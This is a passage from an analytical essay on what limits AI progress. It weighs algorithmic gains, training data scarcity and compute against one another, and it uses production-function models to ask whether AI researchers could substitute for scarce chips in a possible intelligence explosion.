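The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from switching to Transformers, gives a predicted 21.7-fold gain. But when the researchers compared the complete modern model with an LSTM, the standard type of network before the Transformer, they measured only a 7.9-fold gain. Adding published estimates for innovations they had not tested, such as better data, brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

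Their explanation is that some improvements save more as models get larger. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute:

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^−0.067

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. By these curves, every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. In the experiments, that advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy loss target and 29-fold at a harder one. A Transformer with 2017-era components had almost the same exponent as the modern one (−0.089), which suggests that the later refinements save about the same proportion of compute at any size.

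Chinchilla's advice also became more valuable with scale. Kaplan and colleagues' preference for larger models did little harm in small runs, but it wasted more and more compute as runs grew. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct the total gain since the LSTM as follows:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
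|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers, scaled as Kaplan advised | 352x | 72% |
| From Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | 16% |
| Improvements that save the same proportion at any scale | 2.6x | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360x | 100% |

The changes in the first two rows depend on scale and make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times the reconstructed total. Better data, or many small improvements that nobody tested, could account for the difference.

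If this is right, a lot of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from compute. When the Transformer came out in 2017, it offered about a 77-fold efficiency gain over an LSTM. Most of its later advantage came from companies training larger Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of models that differ only in compute. The models' efficiency grows 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. A company that had kept its training runs at their 2017 size would have missed most of the growth in the Transformer's advantage, even with access to all the new research.

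The gain from extra compute also depends on the algorithm. According to the fitted curves, a millionfold increase in compute from 10^16 FLOP cuts the loss above the floor by 60% for an LSTM and by 72% for a Transformer. The better design also saves more compute at larger scales, so some of the progress comes from the two improvements together, and there is no unique way to divide the credit for that joint effect. The first table includes all of it in the share for better methods, so it understates how much progress would slow if compute stopped growing.

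The 88% relies on a very long extrapolation, though. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than Chinchilla, and the final experiments took three days on eight old chips. The researchers then extended the curves by a factor of more than 10,000. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, with the curve held in place at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain would range from 485 to 35,860, though the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it.

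The LSTM's curve is less reliable than the Transformer's because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. Several earlier studies found that changing the design hardly affected the exponent, though one on speech found the same pattern as Gundlach and colleagues. The finding that gains can grow with scale seems likely to hold, but larger experiments could change the 88% figure a lot.

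### Better data counted as better algorithms

Most estimates of algorithmic progress count any improvement that compute does not explain, and much of that improvement may come from better training data. Beren Millidge makes this argument in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text, chosen for the tasks they want models to do well.

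Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested the idea by combining a public training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public dataset from each year. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports that the newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and the newer recipes a gain of 3.7. Together, the improvements amounted to a gain of about 1.57 times a year, roughly half the rate Ho and colleagues estimated.

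These runs were also small, at most 10^19 FLOP, and small models probably benefit most from careful filtering because they can't learn as much. The benchmark consisted mainly of fairly easy multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han also think better recipes mattered mainly because they made large training runs possible, by stopping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A comparison at a fixed, small amount of compute doesn't measure that benefit, which is another reason better methods and more compute are hard to separate.

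### The falling cost of a fixed score

The best evidence that methods are improving fast is how quickly existing capabilities get cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks these benchmarks back to 2023. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

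Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of this fall in cost. Chip performance per dollar has improved about 1.49-fold a year, which leaves almost ninefold a year for everything else. Smaller models and more efficient software must account for much of the remainder, but competition also contributes. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score falls 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it and 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability until rivals catch up, so part of the early fall would reflect shrinking profit margins rather than better methods.

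Other measures show slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given score falls five- to tenfold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared posted prices for 3,208 models and found that the price of a given quality roughly halved each year over 2025 and 2026. Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest model that reaches each score, while Zhu's index follows prices across the whole market.

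Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use many more tokens. The index is sensitive to how one measures quality. Leaving out benchmarks that models may have seen in training changes the yearly decline of 0.73 log points by 0.49.

Compute could still limit the frontier despite a 13-fold yearly fall, because the fall applies to scores that some model has already reached, usually at much greater expense. Once that model exists, other developers know the score is possible and may be able to train smaller models on its answers. This is consistent with the 50-fold drop that Mertens and colleagues found for small models, and with Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, which reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. So a shortage of compute delays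 access to a given capability by perhaps a year, but the evidence on cost doesn't show whether better methods would have produced the leading model without the extra compute.

Epoch AI notes that models improved over a recent year in which training compute did not grow much. This counts more directly against compute, because improvements that depend on larger training runs can't easily explain it. Ho thinks better data is the likelier cause. However, some of the compute behind these improvements may have gone into undisclosed post-training.

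### Chinese developers with less compute

US export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy, so comparing their models with US models is a rough test of how much compute matters relative to algorithms. If compute decides who leads, Chinese developers should trail by an amount that matches their shortage, whereas good researchers should be able to close the gap or overtake if algorithms matter much more.

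China's shortage of compute looks large, but its lag in capabilities is fairly short. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at about 105,000 H100 equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest data center. In October 2026, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at cybersecurity tasks was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI found that it scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

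A Chinese developer with the same methods as its American rivals but one-fourteenth of the compute, the ratio between the two sites, would trail them by roughly 8 to 12 months. That is how long effective compute would take to grow 14-fold. With compute growing fivefold a year and methods improving threefold, it takes about 12 months. If methods improve tenfold a year, it takes about eight.

The observed lag is therefore somewhat shorter than compute alone would predict. However, the ratio between two data centers is only a proxy for the difference in compute between individual developers, and Z.ai may not use Horinger at all. Cybersecurity is also just one skill, and the lag could be longer or shorter for others. Still, a lag of several months is hard to reconcile with either the view that compute hardly matters or the view that 14 times more compute guarantees a long lead.

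DeepSeek's models better support the case for algorithms. When Mertens and colleagues excluded models whose sizes were estimated, DeepSeek-V3 had the highest score in the last period they studied. By the corrected count, it used less than a tenth of the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. A few months after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, DeepSeek nearly matched it with less training compute.

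Part of the explanation may be distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Distillation gives a follower some of the benefit of the leader's compute without paying for it. Epoch AI says DeepSeek's quick catch-up is unsurprising if methods improve severalfold each year, especially if DeepSeek also relied heavily on distillation. But the AI researcher Nathan Lambert has argued that distillation is only part of how Chinese developers keep up, and no one has publicly measured how large a part.

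Distillation helps a follower much more than a leader. Epoch AI points out that it lets a developer reach an existing level of capability with less compute but does not raise the level that the largest training runs can reach. If distillation is most of the reason Chinese developers lag by so little, they would fall further behind whenever American companies kept their best models' outputs from them, but losing access to those outputs would make little difference if the short lag is due to the Chinese developers' own methods.

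## Could a shortage of data be the tighter limit?

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, estimate that web text grows 3% a year, while the compute spent on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, grows fourfold. If those trends continue, developers will eventually have spare chips and no new text to train on. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) calls compute "effectively unbounded" in the long run, since developers can add chips or train for longer, and concludes that data is the true limit. That claim is too strong, because chips cost money and a sensible training run lasts nine months at most. But data can still become the tighter limit if new text runs out before compute does.

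### When the text would run out

The best-known forecast, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens. It projects that language models will use all of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

To estimate the stock, Villalobos and colleagues started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages with some 7,000 bytes of text each. At roughly four bytes per token, and allowing for the uncertainty in each number, this comes to 510 trillion tokens. They judged 10% to 40% of it good enough for training, then multiplied by three to five because a model can learn from the same text more than once. A fifth of 510 trillion, counted three times, is about 300 trillion. The forecast already includes repetition, so repetition can't be counted again as a way around the limit.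 Epoch AI, which published the forecast, gives the stock a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens.

The Chinchilla formula, with its parameter term A/N^α and its data term B/D^β, shows how much text a run needs. For a fixed budget C ≈ 6ND, the loss is lowest when a slightly larger model with slightly less text would be no better:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The exponents are nearly equal, so N and D must grow almost in step, each roughly as the square root of compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, N = D/20, which gives C = 6D²/20, or

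D = √(20C/6)

A hundred times more compute therefore requires only ten times more text. The New York Times puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 FLOP (cited in Parekh 2026, *AI: AI Loops 101*). If all of that were compute-optimal pre-training, it would need about 58 trillion tokens. Using all 300 trillion tokens would take 0.3 × (3 × 10^14)² = 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, or 27 times as much compute. At fivefold growth a year, training compute would reach that level in about two years.

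| Usable stock (tokens) | Compute that would use all of it | Date, at fivefold growth from 10^27 FLOP in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 3 × 10^27 FLOP | Mid-2027 |
| 300 trillion | 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP | Autumn 2028 |
| 1,000 trillion | 3 × 10^29 FLOP | Spring 2030 |

Developers often train a smaller model on more text than is optimal, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. With 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20, the text runs out at a fifth of the compute, and every date in the table comes a year earlier. Spending part of the run on reinforcement learning makes those dates later.

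Private text would help less than its volume suggests. Villalobos and colleagues put social media and messaging apps at around a quadrillion tokens each, but calculated that using all of it would delay running out of data by only about a year and a half. Using it would also be a serious breach of privacy, and competing companies hold different parts of it. Paying people to write isn't promising either. Ten million people typing all day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

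### Reading the same text again

On a second pass, a model picks up patterns that it missed on the first. With more passes it increasingly memorizes the particular documents, which doesn't help it predict new ones. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured this by asking how much fresh text would have brought the same improvement. A token on its second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to half after

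R ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, or about 5.5 at 20 tokens per parameter. Those 5.5 passes are worth 1 + 4.5 × 0.5 = 3.25 times the original text, near the low end of the multiplier in the 2024 forecast. With the amount of text fixed, loss stopped improving at about the same point, however the extra compute was divided between a larger model and more passes.

Larger models tolerate less repetition of the same text. The best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Researchers disagree about what happens when a model has a lot of text for its size, as many commercial models do. Chai and Xiong found that repeats lose value more slowly in that case, while Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that they lose it faster. Chai and Xiong measured the value of a repeat in training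 runs, whereas Qin and colleagues inferred it from a fitted formula, which magnifies small errors. The direct measurement seems more trustworthy, but neither team trained a model close to frontier scale.

Better training recipes can get more out of the same text. Kim and colleagues used a much stronger penalty on large parameter values, which discourages memorizing, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that with unlimited compute, this approach would need 5.17 times less text to match the usual recipe with repeated text. Because the need for text grows only as the square root of compute, a similar saving at the frontier would delay running out of text by about two years. However, their main experiments used 200 million tokens, a tiny fraction of what a frontier model is trained on.

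### Filtering less

Filters score web pages and keep the best, which makes each token more useful but leaves fewer of them. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used public dataset, keeps about 1% of Common Crawl, a large archive of the web. That leaves 3.8 trillion tokens, while a compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters would need 20 trillion.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results at low compute, but it beat all five filtered versions when the model was large enough and made enough passes over the data. This is apparently because a large model can learn from poor text without confusing it with good text. They estimate that the full Common Crawl archive, 240 trillion tokens, could overtake a standard filtered version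 from about 10^30 FLOP, a thousand times GPT-6 Astra's reported compute.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives a formula in which filtering stops being worthwhile at much lower compute. The best percentage of text to keep was 4 × 10^-5 × C^0.25, where C is training compute in FLOP. This reaches 100% at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. But the study started from a collection that other researchers had already cleaned, so keeping all of it was much milder than keeping all raw text. Both results are long extrapolations, and both imply that strict filtering helps a developer who is short of compute but hurts one who is short of text.

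### Rewriting the text

A model can write synthetic training text from scratch or rework existing documents, for example by turning an article into questions and answers. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes reworking as cheaper, with better coverage and variety. It also notes that OpenAI named synthetic data as a key innovation in GPT-5.

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, trained models on a tenth of the ideal amount of text. Whenever a model stopped improving, a second model rewrote the documents and was rewarded for writing clearly, staying faithful to the source and covering what the first model hadn't yet learned. The rewrites were worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many fresh tokens as repeating the original documents. For the two larger models, with 1.1 and 2 billion parameters, they worked better than the same amount of fresh text. But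 the rewriting model had been trained on far more text than the models it was helping, and a frontier developer has no model trained on more text than the one it is building.

Rewriting can't add facts that the source lacks. A model trained repeatedly on its own output, with no source text to keep that output faithful, gradually loses the rare parts of human writing, a problem known as model collapse. Qin and colleagues also found that paraphrases help less as models grow. By their formula, paraphrasing stops helping at about 7 billion parameters, but they trained no model larger than 600 million and used a fixed paraphraser, so a method like Yu and Xiong's might still help larger models.

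### Practicing on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning needs tasks and an automatic check that marks the model's attempts, but no text to imitate. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so reinforcement learning and other post-training supplied all of its gains for 18 months. If so, a leading developer made some of its largest improvements without pre-training a new base model. The account comes from an outside analyst and doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other post-training.

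The method needs a steady supply of tasks that are hard enough to teach the model something but still checkable. *CPMobius* (2026) points out that checkable tasks get more expensive to produce as models overtake human experts. Models can set problems for themselves, but training on these problems sometimes collapses or becomes repetitive. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) judges that generalization from reinforcement learning is still fairly limited, so a developer may have to build separate tasks for each part of a complicated job.

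### Can compute buy data?

These methods all use compute to make up for missing text. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that the real shortage is of trustworthy ways to tell which material is right, since models can generate unlimited amounts of it. AlphaGo Zero could check its results against the rules of Go, and it became superhuman without any human games. AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, learned from millions of mathematical problems, using a proof checker to verify its answers, and reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

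As a rule of thumb, a model with N parameters uses about 6N operations to learn from a token and 2N to write one. If a model of the same size writes k tokens for every one worth keeping, generating and learning from each useful token takes 6N + 2kN operations, or 1 + k/3 times as many as learning from a token of existing text. Keeping one token in three doubles the compute, and keeping one in a hundred multiplies it by about 34. Playing AlphaGo Zero's practice games took roughly 200 times as much compute as learning from them. Generating data this way can take a lot of compute, but a developer with enough chips can do it.

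The main objection to the formula is that it leaves out the time and effort needed to check results. Running a program's tests takes seconds. Finding out whether a business strategy or a drug works can take years, and more chips won't shorten the wait. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* itself lists science, strategy, law and medicine as fields where people can't reliably grade work that is better than their own. A good simulation would solve the problem, since a model can practice in one billions of times. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours of training. But simulating chess requires only the rules of the game, and nobody can write down such complete rules for a hospital or a living cell.

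Forethought replies that future models may need much less data, since people learn a job from only a few years of experience. If a thousand people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, they would supply about 300 years of it. That would be enough only with a learning method as efficient as a human's, which nobody has yet, and only if employers agreed to share what may be their main advantage over competitors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument that data would not become a bottleneck, because most algorithmic progress has let models learn more from the same data. But if much of that progress came from better data, as the previous section suggested, it is poor evidence that models are learning to need less.

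### Robots and laboratories

Robotics has no equivalent of the web, because hardly anyone recorded the forces and movements of everyday tasks until companies started paying for it. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) measured how often a robot succeeded at tasks outside its training. The success rate rose from 17.1% with 300 hours of training data to 27.3% with 5,000 hours and 44.1% with 30,000 hours. The gains showed no sign of leveling off, but the experiment didn't hold compute fixed, so compute may explain part of the improvement.

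If success kept rising at the last step's rate per tenfold increase in data, reaching 90% would take about 4 million hours. That is 130 times the largest dataset in the experiment, but about 2,000 people could collect that much in a year. The trend could easily flatten before then, but it suggests that collecting enough hours is feasible, and companies are already doing so in bulk. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) used over 100,000 hours that people recorded with handheld devices, without a robot. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) assembled 38,100 hours from public robot datasets and first-person videos alone, and suggests that the data barrier may be lower than people assume. Fine work is harder to learn this way. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that a robot can cope well with new objects and surroundings while its manipulation data still limits its precision.

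In biology, the amount of data is a poor guide to how useful it is. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2015 forecast that genomics would produce 2 to 40 million terabytes a year by 2025, at least a thousand times the amount of plain text on the indexed web. Much of that data is nearly duplicate, since any two people's genomes are almost identical, and a sequence alone doesn't show what a mutation does to a patient. Researchers learn that from experiments, which can go only as fast as the cells and people involved.

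### Where data binds in late 2026

Under a practical test from Qin and colleagues, pre-training is limited by compute if more passes over the same text, or paraphrases of it, would still lower the loss, and by data if only new text would. Outsiders can't run this test on the largest models. Forethought thinks limited data is already reducing the gains from larger pre-training runs. In *DeepMind Gemini 3 Lead* (2025), a podcast interview, a leader of Gemini 3's pre-training discussed the shift from seemingly infinite data to limited data. By the calculation above, a run of 10^27 FLOP needs less text than the central estimate of the stock. The best text is much scarcer, so the shortage has probably reduced the gains from pre-training without stopping it.

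The shortage is worse for languages with a smaller share of the web. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). That would be under 7 trillion of the 510 trillion tokens, before any filtering. Models can carry over much of what they learn from other languages, but not facts and usage that appear only in Chinese. China plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

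Expert knowledge that nobody has written down is scarce too, and developers increasingly buy it. 姚 (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that Snorkel AI, which sells ready-made training data, increased its revenue 18-fold in a year. Data is probably the tighter limit for robots and laboratory science, because more compute can't yet replace recordings and experiments. Compute is probably the tighter limit for mathematics and much of programming, where developers can use it to generate and check practice material without waiting for anyone to write it.

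## Can more researchers, human or AI, make up for scarce compute?

A developer with too few chips could hire more researchers or run AI models that do research. Either would produce more ideas, but those ideas would still need testing. Researchers can rarely predict from theory whether a change to a model's design or training will help, so they train models with and without it and compare the results. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers usually design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build software to test it at scale, catch the bugs and add it to a core training run. A failure at any step can delay the rest.

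Small tests use little compute, but their results are misleading when an idea's value changes with scale, as it did for Kaplan and colleagues' advice to favor larger models. Developers therefore also need large tests, and Epoch AI reports that experiments used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024.

AI researchers in general have not always seen compute as their main shortage. In an older CSET survey of more than 400 of them, more named talent than compute as the limit on their choice of projects. They also rejected projects for lack of data more often than for lack of compute. But the respondents who used the most compute worried most about not having enough, and frontier developers use far more than almost anyone in such a survey.

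### How much extra researchers can add

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard one:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the effective amount of research, K is experiment compute, L is research labor (human or AI) and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labor can replace each other. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimizing company will use about σ% more compute per researcher. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

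Suppose σ is 0.5 and the two weights are equal. The exponents all become −1, and the formula simplifies to F = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). With one unit of each input, F is 1. Doubling the researchers raises F to 1/(0.5 + 0.25) = 1.33. With unlimited researchers, 0.5/L falls to zero and F rises to 1/0.5 = 2, so adding researchers while compute stays fixed can at most double research output.

The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities:

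| Research labor, with compute fixed at 1 | σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 35 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | No limit | No limit |

When compute and labor are complements, there is always a ceiling on what adding labor alone can achieve, but it rises very quickly as σ approaches 1. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2 at σ = 0.5, 16 at 0.8 and 512 at 0.9. A ceiling of 512 would hardly matter for a long time, so knowing that compute and labor are complements isn't enough to tell whether scarce compute will soon limit progress.

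The elasticity matters most for the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. In Whitfill and Wu's model, research improves the quality of algorithms, A, at the rate

Ȧ = θA^φ F^λ

Here θ is a constant, φ reflects whether past progress makes further ideas easier or harder to find, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Once AI can replace human researchers, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows along with A.

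If σ is above 1, progress can explode with a fixed stock of chips when φ + λ is greater than 1, a condition Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, F hits its ceiling, and an explosion requires φ alone to be greater than 1. Ideas would then get easier to find so quickly that a fixed staff of humans could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

### Two answers from the same data

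Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that minimizes its costs should follow the rule

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers over the period, and the companies' compute per researcher rose even faster than its relative price fell. That gives σ = 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes.

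Their alternative version replaces K with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models, on the reasoning that tests have to get bigger as frontier models do. This version gives σ = −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

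An invented example shows how the same facts can support both answers. Suppose wages stay constant, the price of compute halves, and a company responds by using four times as much compute per researcher. That implies σ = 2. If frontier models also grew tenfold, a frontier-scale experiment now costs five times as much as before, and the company runs 60% fewer of them per researcher. That implies σ of about 0.57. So the disagreement is about whether researchers need compute in general or frontier-scale experiments in particular.

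Both estimates rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and 11 of them are for DeepMind. Much of the wage data comes from job postings and salary websites. The most serious problem is that the companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year.

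That assumption weakens the near-zero estimate most. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of possible frontier-scale experiments is constant. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, so the estimate of σ depends only on how headcount moved with prices. The regression explains 98% of the variation, but much of that fit is automatic. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed.

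The higher estimate, 2.58, is also sensitive to the data and method. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 means researchers and compute are complements rather than substitutes. Even so, with equal weights on the two, 0.89 would allow research to grow more than 300-fold on fixed compute, so its practical implications are much closer to those of 2.58 than to those of zero.

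Companies could find out more directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But doubling may be too small a change to ask about. In the table, twice the researchers yields 1.33 times the progress at σ = 0.5 and 1.47 times at σ = 2.58, and no manager's guess is that precise. With ten times the researchers, the figures are 1.8 and 4.6, which a manager might be able to tell apart.

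### Which kind of compute runs short

Whitfill and Wu's estimates concern compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues' model of AI improving itself also includes training compute, which makes the next AI system more capable, and inference compute, which runs the AI researchers. A shortage of any of the three could slow the whole process, even if the others were plentiful.

They then ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with all three fixed. It could if

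(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability) > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and estimate the effect of better algorithms at 6.5. The remaining term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

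The actual gain seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when coding tools had no clear benefit for engineers. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive, which is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is an overestimate, and a gain in staff productivity speeds up research as a whole by less, since research needs more than labor.

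This conclusion is fragile, however. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's current best guess, the return to research doubles and the threshold drops to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. AI's effect on research has also probably been rising as models become more useful, but it would fall if more and more AI researchers had to share the same number of experiments. How quickly it fell would depend on σ.

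In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) looks only at inference compute and asks whether a fixed stock of chips could supply enough AI labor. The answer depends on AI's capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all) and its efficiency (how much of that work it does per unit of compute).

AI has to learn to do more research tasks and also become more efficient, because either improvement alone has a limit. If AI can do only half of the tasks, people become the bottleneck. With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, research could then grow about sixfold at most, however many AI researchers the chips could run. If AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same amount of AI labor is spread over more tasks. Total research can never exceed what the human and AI researchers could do between them, so a company whose chips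 can run three AI researchers for every human could at best quadruple its research.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year while the staff of AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. At those rates, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the twofold gain needed to sustain the next doubling. The share of tasks that AI can do has grown much faster than an explosion requires. In simulations that varied the inputs within plausible ranges, both grew fast enough 49% of the time, and efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of cases. Tadepalli cautions that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are judgments.

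This model leaves out experiment compute, as Tadepalli acknowledges, and including it could change the answer a lot. The calculation attributes all past efficiency gains to a growing staff, though the staff also had more chips to experiment with every year. As a rough correction, suppose labor and experiment compute matter equally, σ between them is 1, and experiment compute tripled each year. When experiment compute stops growing, the return on efficiency then falls from 1.07 to about 0.5, and an explosion requires it to exceed 1. Under these assumptions, an explosion on fixed chips would need efficiency to improve about twice as fast, on a logarithmic scale, as Tadepalli estimates.

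### Ways around the limit

AI researchers might need fewer experiments than human researchers do. If they could recognize nine out of ten bad ideas without testing them, they would need much less compute to find the good ones. They could also learn more from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu note that if results at a thousandth of the frontier's scale carried over reliably, a developer could run a thousand useful experiments with the compute needed for one at full scale. Researchers already use scaling laws to do some of this. Hoffmann and colleagues, for example, chose Chinchilla's size by studying smaller models.

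Each improvement in predicting the results of large training runs from small ones raises the limit that compute places on research only once. To keep raising it, AI would have to get steadily better at making these predictions. Nobody knows how far they can improve, but this seems the most promising way around a chip shortage because it directly reduces the compute that research needs.

More efficient code helps too. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. But code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point about training methods. If half of the compute goes to parts of the process that AI can't improve, eliminating the other half would only double efficiency. More efficient training also doesn't allow more frontier-scale experiments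 if the developer uses the saved compute to train a bigger model, because each experiment then has to be bigger too.

Some methods may not help at all without larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give the extreme case C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until training compute grows. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found methods that favor large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute were fixed, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do. This is plausible, but no frontier developer has had to work this way.

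AI agents that do research also need chips to run. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI inference a day at the prices customers pay. At $2 an hour per chip, that would rent about a dozen H100s all day. OpenAI's real cost is presumably lower, but the chips that run these agents can't run experiments at the same time.

So far, AI agents have struggled to find new training methods even when they had compute available. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In that paper's technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. These results are early and based on a single technique.

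Agents do better at speeding up code, but their progress soon slows. In the NanoGPT contest, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Cunningham and colleagues report that agents found the first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors cost more at first, around $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, but further spending on them kept producing gains for longer.

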